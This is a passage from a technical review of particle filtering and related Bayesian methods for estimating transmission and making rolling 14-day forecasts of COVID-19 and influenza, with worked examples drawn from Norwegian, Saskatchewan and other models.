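Admissions alone give C slightly more weight than B, and the weighted average of the predicted admissions is 9.9. But C also predicted three deaths, and a single death is about 2.5 times as probable under B. Using both streams gives B much more weight than C, lowering the average to 9.0 and the effective sample size from 2.1 to 1.8. To get the marginal likelihood for the day, the filter multiplies the admissions and deaths probabilities for each particle and averages the three products, which gives about 0.018.

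The assumed noise affects how quickly the weights become unequal. With a negative binomial distribution and $r = 5$, as in the Saskatchewan model, the final weights would be 0.12, 0.57 and 0.31, and the effective sample size would be 2.3.

A filter that resamples only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles would not resample here, since 1.8 is more than 1.5. Storvik and colleagues resample every day. The simplest method, multinomial resampling, makes three independent draws, picking each particle with probability equal to its weight. It loses C 36% of the time, even though C has 29% of the weight.

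Residual resampling, which both the Norwegian team and Birrell and colleagues used, reduces this randomness. It multiplies each weight by the number of particles, which gives 0.09, 2.04 and 0.87 expected copies. It then guarantees the whole-number copies, here two of B, and draws only the remaining particle at random, with the leftover fractions 0.09, 0.04 and 0.87 as probabilities. Each particle's expected number of copies is the same, but C now disappears only 13% of the time. Temfack and Wyse report that the alternatives to multinomial resampling have generally performed better in empirical studies.

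The two copies of B are identical at first. During the next day's propagation they draw different random numbers of infections, so they separate.

### Why the particles run out

After enough updates without resampling, one particle has almost all the weight, a problem called degeneracy. Resampling removes particles with little weight but can replace them with many copies of a few others, so the particles may still cover too little of the posterior. The effective sample size is then misleadingly high because resampling makes the weights equal again, so modellers should calculate it before resampling.

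Adding streams makes degeneracy worse. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed across $M$ particles with variance $v$, the effective sample size is roughly $M e^{-v}$. Suppose each stream independently adds 0.5 to the variance. The effective sample size is then 61% of $M$ with one stream and 1.8% with eight, so keeping 1,000 effective particles takes about 1,650 particles with one stream and about 55,000 with eight. Degeneracy also builds up over time. With one stream and no resampling, 150,000 particles would have an effective sample size of about seven after 20 days.

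Real streams vary together, because a particle with too many infections predicts too many cases, admissions and deaths. This makes the variance grow even faster. A new stream can also cause problems on the day it arrives. In one version of the Norwegian model, which had an extra unknown parameter, separate runs of the filter began to give somewhat different parameter estimates on the day in August 2020 when the test data entered.

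Larger states are harder to estimate because each particle must be right about more things at once. If a model has ten regions and each particle has an even chance of being plausible in each, only about one particle in 1,000 is plausible in all ten. The Norwegian model's state is very large, with 3,157 numbers, partly because it records both where people live and where they currently are. But one value of R applies to all 11 counties, and the team compares the particles only with national totals, so particles don't have to match each county separately.

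Li and colleagues deliberately kept the state of their Saskatchewan model small. They did not track people's vaccination status after infection, so in the model an infected vaccinated person is as likely to need hospital care as an infected unvaccinated one. They call this grossly unrealistic, although the changing hospital share can partly make up for it. They also warn that dividing the population by age or region does not consistently improve the results, because a larger state needs more particles and more data.

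### Keeping enough different particles

More particles help, but when the weights are very uneven the number required grows exponentially, so modellers also try to place particles where they are likely to fit. Instead of simulating the next day blindly, the filter can draw the new state from a proposal distribution $q$ that takes today's counts into account. The weight then needs a correction:

$$w_t^{(i)} = W_{t-1}^{(i)}\; \frac{p(y_t \mid x_t^{(i)})\; f(x_t^{(i)} \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)})}{q(x_t^{(i)} \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)},\, y_t)}$$

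Here $f$ is the probability of the move under the epidemic model. If the proposal makes a jump in infections twice as likely as the model does, the formula halves the weight of the particles that make the jump. In the bootstrap filter $q$ equals $f$, so they cancel.

The drawback is that $f$ must now have a formula. It usually doesn't for a large simulator with random travel between counties, which is one reason the Norwegian team used the simple version. The delays also limit the benefit, because today's admissions carry little information about today's infections and so don't help much in deciding where to move the particles.

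Some filters perturb the particles instead. Ul Haq and Richard (2026), in *Stochastic network epidemic model and particle filter*, applied one to influenza in Japan. Their filter keeps the half of the particles closest to the observed count. It duplicates the better half of these and replaces each of the others with two particles whose transmission rates are slightly higher and slightly lower. If too few particles fit, it perturbs all of them by more, which helps it follow a sudden change. But the filter copies particles by rank rather than likelihood, so their spread depends partly on the chosen size of the perturbation, and an interval taken from them is not a true credible interval.

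Tempering helps on days when the data are unusually informative. The filter raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, then increases the power in stages until it reaches 1. In the three-particle example, a power of one half gives weights of 0.11, 0.54 and 0.35 and an effective sample size of 2.4. The filter can resample at that point, move the particles and then apply the rest of the likelihood. It has to move the particles because the second stage would otherwise start from identical copies.

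Birrell and colleagues tested this on a simulated influenza epidemic, modelled on England's in 2009, in which a public health intervention on day 83 abruptly changed how cases reached the data. Their algorithm uses the same weighting and resampling steps, but each particle is a set of parameter values, and the epidemic model has no randomness. The copies made by resampling would therefore stay identical, so the algorithm then proposes small changes to each particle and accepts or rejects each change based on how well it fits all the data so far.

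Before the intervention, the algorithm gave roughly the same estimates as a full refit of the model. Afterwards, the version without tempering disagreed with the refit until about day 100 when the data were confirmed cases, and never agreed with it when the data were the noisier family-doctor consultations. With tempering and enough moves, the estimates from confirmed cases matched the refit by day 87, differing from it no more than repeated refits differed from each other.

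### How late data change the estimate of the past

A particle with a high R on 1 March produces more infections that day than one with a low R, but most of the resulting hospital admissions come around 15 March. Until then, the admissions data hardly distinguish the two particles.

Suppose half the particles have an R of 0.9 on 1 March and half have an R of 1.3, so the estimate that day is 1.10. On 15 March the low-R particles predict 16 admissions, the high-R particles predict 24, and the hospitals report 25. With Poisson noise, the high-R particles now have 89% of the weight. This raises the estimate of R for 1 March from 1.10 to 1.26.

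Fixed-lag smoothing is the routine way to make this revision. Each particle keeps a record of its recent values of R, and resampling copies the record along with the particle. To estimate R on day $t$, the filter waits $\ell$ days and averages the recorded values over the particles that remain:

$$\hat R_{t \mid t+\ell} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} R_t^{(i)}$$

Storvik and colleagues used a lag of 24 days, ten days longer than the average time from infection to admission. For the most recent days they used whatever later data existed, so the estimate for yesterday used only one extra day of data.

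A much longer lag would make the estimates less reliable, because resampling gradually reduces the number of different histories. Suppose a filter has 20,000 particles, an effective sample size of 4,000 each day and multinomial resampling. Any two particles then have a 1 in 4,000 chance of sharing a parent at each step. Today's particles descend from roughly 330 different ancestors 24 days ago, but from only about 16 ancestors 500 days ago, which is too few to estimate a credible interval.

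Smoothing changes the published history of R but not today's particles. The number of infectious people in each surviving particle already follows from that particle's own past, so a forecast can start directly from the surviving particles.

If Monday's admissions arrive on Thursday, the basic algorithm has already advanced its particles past Monday. The simplest remedy is to store what each particle predicted for Monday and multiply its weight by the probability of the late count given that prediction. This works as long as the surviving particles' predictions for Monday still differ. If a hospital corrects a count that the filter has already used, the agency can go back to the particles it stored on the day before the error and rerun the filter from there. For a model of Norway's size, one day's particles take up about half a gigabyte, so keeping a few weeks of them is practical.

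Reweighting can only change the weights of histories that particles already have, so Rosato, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements*, simulate the last few days again each time, using all the counts that have arrived for those days. They tested the method on simulated epidemics with a daily stream and a second stream that arrived three days late. The filter estimated the probability that an outbreak was under way. The table shows the mean squared error of these estimates, averaged over 50 simulations.

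| Days simulated again | One outbreak | Two outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

The filter in the first row did not use the late stream, so part of the improvement comes from having more data. The filter also used the same type of model that generated the epidemics, an advantage it would not have with real data. Simulating seven past days along with the current one takes about eight times as much simulation as the basic filter.

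### Computing costs

The Norwegian filter used 20,000 particles. A run over 500 days took about five hours on a server with 128 cores, or about 36 seconds per day of data. An agency that stores its particles can thus add a new day in under a minute, and has to repeat the full run only when it changes the model or the past data. The simulations are easy to divide between processors, but resampling requires the processors to exchange particles, and Storvik and colleagues found that using too many cores could slow the filter down.

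They also tried 2,000 particles, which gave similar estimates of R, and concluded that 2,000 might have been enough for R. They needed more to estimate the number of people in each compartment and the marginal likelihood. A bed forecast starts from the compartment numbers, so a stable estimate of R alone doesn't show that a filter has enough particles for forecasting.

Li and colleagues used 150,000 particles for the city of Saskatoon. They do not report a running time, but their model's time steps are 0.001 days long, so each day of data takes 150 million particle steps. The Norwegian model uses six-hour steps and takes 80,000 particle steps a day, though each one covers 11 counties and the travel between them.

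The most direct way to check whether a filter has enough particles is to repeat the run with different random numbers. Li and colleagues ran their filter five times and measured its error against each data series. The 95% confidence interval for the average error stayed within 1% of the average for the total error, and within about 7% for cumulative cases. Repeated runs measure only the filter's random error, so they would also agree if the model were wrong.

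### Refitting with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) works on the whole data series at once. It starts from one set of values for the unknowns, proposes a change, calculates how well the changed model fits all the data, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the accepted values follow the posterior. When a new day of data arrives, the procedure has to start again on the longer series.

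For 245 days of influenza data in seven age groups, Birrell and colleagues needed 700,000 iterations and more than six million evaluations of parts of the model. This took almost four hours on a desktop computer with eight processors. They accept that this may be fast enough for real-time use, but it leaves little time to correct a mistake or try another version of the model.

Their sequential algorithm was faster than MCMC on each day, and its running time fell as the epidemic went on, while MCMC's rose. On days when the particles did not need moving, it took almost no time. However, they ran it on 255 processors, so the comparison shows how long an agency would wait, not how much computing each method needs. Moving the particles also requires going through all the past data, so Temfack and Wyse do not regard the algorithm as strictly sequential.

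MCMC was sometimes less accurate than the particle filter. Just after the intervention in the simulated epidemic, the consultation data contained little information about some of the parameters. On days 85 and 86, the MCMC chain stayed in one part of the range of plausible values, while the particles covered the whole range.

MCMC is even harder to use for epidemic models with random transmission. The Norwegian group could not get it to work with an earlier version of their model, because a small change in the parameters could produce a very different random epidemic. Particle MCMC avoids this problem by rerunning the filter for each proposed set of parameters, but it is slow. Even with only 250 particles, one run of the filter took about ten minutes on four cores, so a chain of 10,000 runs would take about 69 days. The team's attempts had not converged after several days.

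MCMC is better when the model is quick to run, the main aim is to estimate fixed quantities such as the infectious period, or the epidemic is already over. A basic particle filter handles fixed parameters poorly because resampling keeps reducing the number of different values and nothing replaces them. The particle filter is better when the model is random, R keeps changing and the agency needs a new estimate every morning. An agency can also use both, as Birrell and colleagues did when they used MCMC to restart their particles at several points in the epidemic.

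### Ensemble Kalman filters

The ensemble Kalman filter also simulates many copies of the epidemic forward, but it does not weight them. It moves each copy towards the observed count:

$$x_t^{(i)} = \tilde x_t^{(i)} + K_t\left(y_t + v^{(i)} - H\tilde x_t^{(i)}\right), \qquad K_t = \Sigma H^{\top}\left(H\Sigma H^{\top} + V\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\tilde x_t^{(i)}$ is the simulated state and $H\tilde x_t^{(i)}$ is the count it predicts. $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the simulated states, $V$ is the variance of the observation noise, and $v^{(i)}$ is a random draw of that noise. The gain $K_t$ determines how far each copy moves.

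In the earlier example the three predictions were 4, 8 and 12 admissions. Their variance is 16, and Poisson noise has a variance of about 8, so the gain is 16/(16 + 8) = 2/3. When 10 people are admitted, each prediction moves two thirds of the way to 10, and the new values are 8, 9.3 and 10.7 before the random noise is added. Their average is 9.3, compared with 9.9 in the particle filter. The update also changes the rest of the state. If copies with more admissions also have more infectious people, the copies that move up gain infectious people.

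Since every copy survives, the ensemble method needs far fewer copies and handles a large state more easily. However, it assumes that the states and errors are roughly normally distributed. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* tests how much this assumption reduces accuracy, using three simulated epidemics with one stream of daily cases. The ensemble and particle versions both ran with 1,000 sets of parameter values and 200 simulated states for each set. The ensemble version took 467, 639 and 543 seconds on the three epidemics, and the particle version took 2,277, 3,929 and 3,766 seconds. The average error in daily infections was 3.1 for the ensemble version and 3.3 for the particle version in the first epidemic, and 4.8 and 4.7 in the second.

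The results come from one stream with fairly high counts. According to the same work, the ensemble method can overstate uncertainty when counts are very low. A single province often has only a few intensive-care admissions or deaths a day. The particle filter is safer for such data because it uses the exact probability of each count. The ensemble method is more attractive for a national model with many regions and hundreds of cases a day in each, because a particle filter would need an impractical number of particles.

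## Changing transmission and uncertain fixed parameters

Some quantities in an epidemic model change from day to day, and modellers treat others as constant. Transmission can change within days of a lockdown, a holiday or the arrival of a new variant, while the average time from infection to infectiousness changes slowly. The filter needs a rule for how much each changing quantity can change from one day to the next, and either one value or a distribution of possible values for each constant.

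*A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* lets only transmission vary over time. Letting more parameters vary makes the likelihood estimates noisier, raises the risk of degeneracy and can bias comparisons between models.

Fixing a constant at one value leaves any uncertainty about it out of the model's intervals. Storvik and colleagues estimated the delays and hospital shares from other data and, for simplicity, did not carry the uncertainty in those estimates into the filter. Some of the Saskatchewan constants are judgements. For example, Li and colleagues assumed that 80% of diagnosed people outside hospital cut their contacts to a fifth of normal and the other 20% did not change theirs, which gives a mixing rate of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 for every particle.

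### Three rules for a changing R

The Norwegian team compared three rules for R. All of them hold R constant until 8 March 2020 and then let it change daily. With $L_t = \log R_t$ and a random shock $\varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$, the rules are:

$$\text{random walk:}\quad L_t = L_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\text{autoregression:}\quad L_t = a L_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\text{occasional jumps:}\quad L_t = \begin{cases} L_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 1-\phi \\ L_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t & \text{with probability } \phi \end{cases}$$

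The logarithm keeps R positive and makes a doubling as likely as a halving. In the autoregression, $a$ is below 1, so each day $\log R$ moves part of the way back to 0, and R moves back towards 1. In a more general version, $\log R$ returns to a level $\mu$ that the filter estimates, but the estimate was very close to zero, so the team fixed $\mu$ at 0.

The posterior medians were $\sigma = 0.176$ for the random walk; $a = 0.563$ and $\sigma = 0.340$ for the autoregression; and $\phi = 0.158$ and $\sigma = 0.574$ for the jump model. With this value of $\phi$, the jump model changes R about once every six days.

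### How the rule sets the forecast's width

During a forecast no new data arrive to correct R, so the rule for how R changes alone determines how far its range can widen. In the random walk, the variances of the daily shocks add up, so the standard deviation of $\log R$ is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$ after $h$ days, and 0.176 × 3.74 = 0.659 after 14 days. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 1.29 on the log scale, or a factor of $e^{1.29} \approx 3.6$ in R. If R is 1 today, its range in two weeks is about 0.28 to 3.6.

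In the autoregression, old shocks fade. A shock from $k$ days ago has shrunk by a factor of $a^k$, so the variance after $h$ days is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-a^{2h}}{1-a^2}$$

After 14 days $a^{2h}$ is practically zero, so the standard deviation is $0.340/\sqrt{1-0.563^2} = 0.411$. Since $e^{1.96 \times 0.411} \approx 2.2$, the range is 0.45 to 2.2.

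The table shows the factor by which R could rise or fall, at 95% probability, if today's R is known exactly. The figures for the jump model allow for the random number of jumps.

| Days ahead | Random walk | Autoregression | Occasional jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 5.8 |

Of the three rules, the autoregression gives the widest forecast interval one day ahead and the narrowest 14 days ahead. All three were fitted to the same data and gave similar estimates of past R, so an agency that looked only at the fitted curves would have little warning of how much the forecasts differ.

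The effect on a forecast of counts depends on the delay between infection and the event being counted. Suppose each infection leads to new ones exactly five days later, roughly the generation time that Storvik and colleagues give. Infections on day 14 then depend on R on days 4, 9 and 14. The 95% range for those infections is a factor of about 15 either way under the random walk and about 4 under the autoregression. The choice between the two models matters much less for hospital admissions, because most admissions over the next two weeks come from infections that have already occurred.

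The rule also changes the median forecast of R. If R is 1.5 today, its median stays at 1.5 under the random walk but falls to about 1.08 in three days and 1.01 in a week under the autoregression. Storvik and colleagues consider this fall reasonable for Norway, where the government tightened rules quickly when R rose and relaxed them when the epidemic seemed under control. In a country that responded slowly, the autoregression would forecast the end of a wave that was still growing. The three rules gave similar average forecasts from 1 July 2021, but R was already close to 1 then, so the comparison hardly tested this difference.

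To choose between the rules, the team compared their marginal likelihoods. Averaged over five runs, the log marginal likelihood was −3,009.6 for the autoregression, −3,024.6 for the jumps and −3,032.8 for the random walk. The gap of 15 between the first two is larger than the filter's random error. Over 500 days, this means the autoregression gave each day's counts about 3% more probability on average than the jumps did. Because these probabilities are for the next day's counts, they favour the autoregression for one-day forecasts but only indirectly support its narrow range at 14 days. The team wrote that comparing the rules on prediction needed more work.

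*A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* prefers the random walk because a stationary process, such as the autoregression, assumes that the pattern of variation stays the same over time. That assumption may well fail in an epidemic with changing policies. The stationary process still did better on the Norwegian data, perhaps because the policy response was so regular.

Some models hold transmission constant during a forecast. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* estimates a random walk for transmission in the 2022 US mpox outbreak, with a daily standard deviation of 0.072. If the walk continued for 14 days, the 95% range for transmission would extend to a factor of 1.7 in either direction. The published 14-day forecasts, however, keep transmission at its last estimated value. In the forecast from 4 August,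 near the peak, only 43% of the later daily counts fell inside the 95% intervals. Continuing the random walk would have widened those intervals, but it would still not have predicted the downturn.

### Saskatchewan's four moving parameters

The Saskatchewan model lets four parameters move, each between fixed limits. For a parameter $\theta$ with lower limit $l$ and upper limit $u$, a bounded logit scale works like this:

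$$z = \log\frac{\theta - l}{u - \theta}, \qquad \theta = l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The random changes apply to $z$, which can take any value, while $\theta$ always stays between its limits.

| Parameter | Lower limit | Upper limit | Standard deviation on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate | 0 | 0.4918 (an R0 of 6) | 10 |
| Share of symptomatic people who need hospital | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
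| Share of undiagnosed symptomatic people who seek care but are not admitted | 0.1 | 0.821 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency of testing | 0.01 | 0.25 | 5 |

The main text of Li and colleagues does not give the time unit of these standard deviations, and the unit matters a lot. If 10 were the standard deviation of a whole day's change, a transmission rate in the middle of its range would have a 77% chance of being within 5% of one of the limits the next day. An earlier paper from the same group writes the noise as a rate of change. If the program draws such a rate at each of its 1,000 time steps per day, the daily standard deviation is $10/\sqrt{1000} = 0.32$, which is much more plausible. Starting from a transmission rate equivalent to an R0 of 1.2, the 95% range after 14 days would then be an R0 of 0.14 to 4.3. The upper end is 3.6 times the starting value, the same factor as in Norway's random walk.

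The limits are also assumptions. When the more transmissible Delta variant arrived, the team had to raise the upper limit for transmission by hand, because otherwise no particle could have had a high enough transmission rate, whatever the data.

### Why fixed parameters collapse

Suppose the infectious period is unknown but constant, and each particle starts with its own value drawn from the prior. After resampling, copies of the same particle diverge because infections are random, but they all keep the same infectious period.

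Even with equal weights, one round of multinomial resampling loses about 37% of the distinct values, and the losses accumulate over rounds. In the earlier example with 20,000 particles and an effective sample size of 4,000, the particles on day 500 descend from only about 16 of the particles on day 0, so at most about 16 of the original 20,000 infectious periods are left. A credible interval based on 16 values is of little use, and if all of them are wrong, later data cannot restore a better one.

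A simple remedy is to add a little noise to the values after each update. This lets the constant drift slowly, and the modeller has to choose how much noise to add. The Liu–West filter limits the resulting spread by also pulling the values towards their average. On simulated data, *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* found that this filter, with 10,000 particles, gave less accurate parameter estimates and wider, less stable intervals than the nested method described below.

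### Sufficient statistics

Storvik and colleagues avoid storing a value of $\sigma$ in each particle. For the random walk, everything a particle's history reveals about $\sigma$ is contained in two numbers, the number of days $t$ and the sum of the squared daily changes in $\log R$. These are sufficient statistics. With a gamma prior on $1/\sigma^2$, the posterior has a formula:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sim \text{Gamma}\left(2.4 + \frac{t}{2},\ \ 0.28 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(L_s - L_{s-1})^2\right)$$

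Each day every particle updates its sum, draws a fresh $\sigma$ from this distribution and uses it to move R. If the squared changes add up to 3.1 after 100 days, the distribution is Gamma(52.4, 1.83), and 95% of the draws of $\sigma$ lie between about 0.16 and 0.22. Two copies of the same particle draw different values, so the particles do not all end up with the same $\sigma$.

The method needs a formula for the posterior given the particle's history. The three rules for R have one, but the infectious period inside a large simulator usually does not, so the Norwegian team kept such parameters fixed. The sums can also degenerate because the histories they summarise increasingly share the same ancestors. Two independent runs of the autoregression agreed on $a$ and $\sigma$, but adding $\mu$ as an extra parameter made separate runs disagree once the test data were included.

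### Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo

Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo (particle MCMC) avoids the collapse by rerunning the whole filter for each proposed set of parameters $\theta^*$. It uses the estimated marginal likelihood $\hat p(y_{1:T} \mid \theta^*)$ to decide whether to accept the proposal, replacing the current set $\theta$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\hat p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta^*)\,p(\theta^*)\,q(\theta\mid\theta^*)}{\hat p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,q(\theta^*\mid\theta)}\right\}$$

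where $p(\theta)$ is the prior and $q$ is the distribution of proposals. Since the particle filter's likelihood estimate is correct on average, the chain converges to the exact posterior even though each estimate is noisy.

The noise can make convergence very slow. The log-likelihood estimates from the five Norwegian runs of the autoregression differed by up to 7.5. If a chain has accepted parameters with the highest of these estimates, and the next proposal is just as good but gets the lowest, the chain accepts it with probability $e^{-7.5}$, or about 1 in 1,800. The chain can therefore stay at the same parameters for a long time. Using more particles reduces the noise but makes every step slower.

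An agency can still run particle MCMC occasionally, outside the daily cycle. Li and colleagues held the ratio between the number of infected people and the virus concentration in wastewater constant in their daily filter, using a value from a separate particle MCMC analysis.

### SMC² and its ensemble version

SMC² runs an outer particle filter over parameter values, and each of its particles has its own inner particle filter for the state of the epidemic. When a count arrives, each inner filter estimates the probability of that count under its parameter values, and the outer filter multiplies the corresponding particle's weight by that estimate.

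When the effective sample size of the outer set falls below half the set's size, the algorithm resamples the parameters and then moves each one with a few steps of particle MCMC. These moves supply new values, which keeps the set from collapsing to a few distinct ones. The result converges to the exact posterior as the numbers of inner and outer particles grow.

The moves take a lot of computation because each one reruns an inner filter over all the data so far. With 1,000 parameter sets and 200 states for each, an ordinary day takes 200,000 one-day simulations. If each parameter set needs five moves on day 100, that day takes another 100 million simulations, 500 times the usual number. An agency that needs a report every morning has to plan for such days.

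The ensemble version, eSMC², replaces each inner particle filter with an ensemble Kalman filter, which approximates the probability of the count with a normal distribution. In the earlier example, the predictions of 4, 8 and 12 admissions have a mean of 8, and their variance plus the observation noise is 24. A normal distribution with these values gives a count of 10 a probability of about 0.075, while the particle filter's average is 0.070. The approximation is close here, but adding ensemble members does not remove the difference. eSMC² is therefore not guaranteed to reach the exact posterior, but it runs faster.

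On 240 days of US mpox data, eSMC² took about 16 minutes and SMC² nearly two and a half hours, and their estimates were very similar. The mean infectious period, for example, was 18.2 days (95% credible interval 15.2 to 22.2) under eSMC². In two of the three simulated epidemics, the two methods' estimates differed notably only for the volatility of the transmission rate. An error in this parameter matters because the parameter sets the width of any forecast in which transmission keeps changing.

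### Norway's split method

Norway also had a regional model, with separate transmission rates for its 11 counties. Each rate was constant between dates that the team chose in advance, such as when local rules changed. By April 2021 the model had 94 of these regional parameters.

Engebretsen and colleagues estimated the parameters by approximate Bayesian computation, which needs no likelihood formula. The computer draws a set of parameters, simulates the epidemic and keeps the set if the simulated counts are within a tolerance of the real ones. Once it has 1,000 accepted sets, it tightens the tolerance to the 80th percentile of their errors and draws new candidates near the accepted ones. They used separate tolerances for Oslo and neighbouring Viken because these populous counties would otherwise have dominated the fit.

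With almost 100 parameters, the standard procedure did not converge in useful time. The team therefore split the epidemic into four periods and estimated them in turn. For the first split, on 1 August 2020, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the first period using data up to 15 August, so that the last transmission rates before the split also reflect some later data.
2. Save the 1,000 accepted parameter sets and their simulated epidemics.
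3. Restart from the saved states on 17 July, 15 days before the split, because about 90% of hospital admissions occur within 15 days of infection.
4. Estimate only the transmission rates after 1 August, choosing one of the 1,000 saved epidemics as the past for each new simulation.

After the first round, the method is more likely to reuse saved epidemics that led to accepted simulations. If a saved epidemic appeared $n$ times among the 1,000 accepted simulations, the probability of selecting it in the next round is $(n + 0.001)/1001$. This probability is about 1% if the epidemic appeared ten times, and one in a million if it never appeared. The number of different saved epidemics in use can therefore shrink, much as in a particle filter.

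The method loses part of the dependence between past and recent transmission. Estimates with a higher than average R in one period usually have a lower R in the next, because the data limit the total number of infections. Suppose infections grew by 44% over two generations. An R of 1.2 in both generations fits, and so does 1.5 followed by 0.96. If the saved pasts all have a first value between 1.1 and 1.3, later evidence for 1.5 can only increase the weight of those nearest 1.3. The 15-day overlap reduces this loss, but the team could not say how much remained and had not studied the method's convergence in theory.

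### A test of the settings on real influenza data

Modellers have to choose the volatility of transmission and the noise in the counts, or at least priors for them. In *Predictive accuracy of particle filtering in dynamic models supporting outbreak projections* (2017), Safarishahrbijari, Teyhouee and colleagues tested how these choices affect forecasts. They used 91 days of confirmed H1N1 influenza cases from Manitoba, Canada, starting on 6 October 2009. The filter had 10,000 particles, each with its own changing contact rate and reported share of cases.

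The team stopped the filter on day 35, 42, 49 or 56 and forecast all the remaining days. It tried daily counts, three-day totals and weekly totals, seven volatilities for the contact rate (from 0.125 to 8), and six values of the dispersion parameter $r$, where a higher $r$ means less noise. It measured error as the squared difference between each particle's forecast and the actual count, averaged over 1,000 sampled particles and all forecast days.

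The table shows the errors at the lowest volatility and the least noise.

| Last day of data | Daily counts | Three-day totals | Weekly totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 455 | 12,808 | 153,010 |
| 42 | 169 | 4,647 | 44,106 |
| 49 | 13 | 1,125 | 5,224 |
| 56 | 0 | 90 | 295 |

By day 35 a filter with weekly totals has had only five updates, so a large advantage for daily counts is plausible, but its exact size is doubtful. Without filtering, the model's error should not depend on how often counts arrive, yet the reported errors were 102 million with daily data, 387 million with three-day data and 576 million with weekly data. Random variation or the way the team calculated the errors may explain this. Even if the filtered weekly error on day 35 is divided by 5.7, the ratio of the unfiltered weekly error to the unfiltered daily error, it is still about 60 times the filtered daily error.

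Volatility and noise interacted. The next table shows the errors with daily counts up to day 35.

| Volatility of the contact rate | r = 2 | r = 8 | r = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 354 | 381 | 455 |
| 2 | 3,327 | 1,568 | 904 |

When the contact rate moved slowly, the noise level made little difference. When it moved freely, a filter that gave the counts more weight constrained it better. Across all the settings, errors at volatilities up to 2 did not differ significantly from those at 0.125, but errors at 4 and 8 were much larger. The best volatility also depended on the date. With data up to day 49 and $r = 32$, the error was 5 at a volatility of 2 and 13 at 0.125.

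This measure of error favours narrow forecasts. Averaged over particles, the squared error equals the squared error of the mean forecast plus the variance of the particles. A forecast with the right mean and a standard deviation of 20 cases therefore scores 400, even if its intervals are as wide as they should be. Safarishahrbijari and colleagues did not measure coverage, so we cannot tell from their results which volatility gives reliable intervals, and they studied only one outbreak and horizons of five to eight weeks. Li and colleagues nevertheless refer readers to this work for the sensitivity of their COVID-19 model.

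### Can a moving R hide a wrong model?

A model that lets R vary freely over time can fit past data well even when its other assumptions are wrong. Suppose infections are steady, but people switch to home tests and the share of infections that laboratories detect halves over ten days. A model with a constant detection share will attribute the fall in cases to lower transmission. Ten days is two generations, so the model will fit the reported cases closely but estimate an R of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ when the true value is 1.

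A second stream can expose the error, because hospital admissions will not fall. But if the hospital share can also vary over time, the model may raise that share and keep the low R. Saskatchewan's model can compensate in more ways than Norway's, because it lets four parameters vary and Norway's lets only R vary. However, the narrow limits on Saskatchewan's hospital share prevent most of this compensation.

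The reply to this objection is that flexibility can worsen a model's predictions of counts it has not yet used. Suppose two models both expect 20 admissions tomorrow, one with a standard deviation of 5 and the other, whose R moves more freely, with 15. If 22 people are admitted, the count was 2.8 times as probable under the narrower model. If 40 are admitted, it was about 400 times as probable under the wider one. One such surprise offsets about six ordinary days, so a very flexible model scores worse overall unless surprises are frequent. The marginal likelihood includes this penalty because it is the product of these daily probabilities.

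Next-day predictions penalise unnecessary changes in the estimated R, but they are a weak test of whether transmission really changed. In the home-testing example, an R of 0.71 predicts the next day's cases well while people are still switching to home tests. Once the switching stops, reported cases level off, but a 14-day forecast that keeps R at 0.71 predicts that they will fall to 38% of their present level. An error in R that barely affects next-day predictions can therefore make a 14-day forecast very inaccurate. Even accurate 14-day forecasts would not prove that the estimated R was correct, because different combinations of hidden quantities can predict the same counts.

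## How a rolling 14-day forecast is made and matched with later data

A 14-day forecast starts from the particles at the end of the forecast origin, the last day whose data the filter uses. From there, the model alone moves each particle forward, because there are no later counts to weight the particles. The agency repeats this as new data arrive and later compares each forecast with the counts for the days it covered.

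### One forecast cycle

For a forecast made on 1 March, the steps are:

1. Filter. Update the particles with all the counts available on 1 March, and save them.
2. Stop weighting. If the weights are unequal, resample once so that every particle counts equally.
3. Run forward. Simulate each particle from 2 to 15 March, with different random numbers for copies of the same particle.
4. Add reporting noise. For each particle and day, draw a count from the observation model around the expected count.
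5. Take quantiles. Sort the drawn counts for each day. With 10,000 particles, the 95% prediction interval runs from about the 250th value to the 9,750th.
6. Archive. Store the forecast with its date, its data and the version of the model, before any later counts arrive.
7. Repeat. When the next counts arrive, go back to the particles saved in step 1, update them and start a new forecast.

Plank, Watson and Maclaren (2024), in *Near-term forecasting of Covid-19 cases and hospitalisations in Aotearoa New Zealand*, made forecasts this way every week, using 100,000 particles and drawing one count per particle. Their model calculates new infections directly from recent infections and R, without compartments, but the forecast steps are the same. In Saskatchewan, Li and colleagues started a new forecast every day. Scripts checked the data, ran the model and produced the reports, so staff had little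 to do besides fetch the confidential data.

### Where the spread comes from

The particles' forecasts differ for five reasons.

| Source of spread | How it enters the forecast |
|---|---|
| Present state | Particles start with different numbers of infected people and hospital patients |
| Parameters | Particles have different values for uncertain constants, such as the share of cases who need hospital |
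| Future transmission | R continues to change at random in each particle |
| Chance events | The numbers of infections, recoveries and admissions are random draws |
| Reporting noise | The reported count is a random draw around its expected value |

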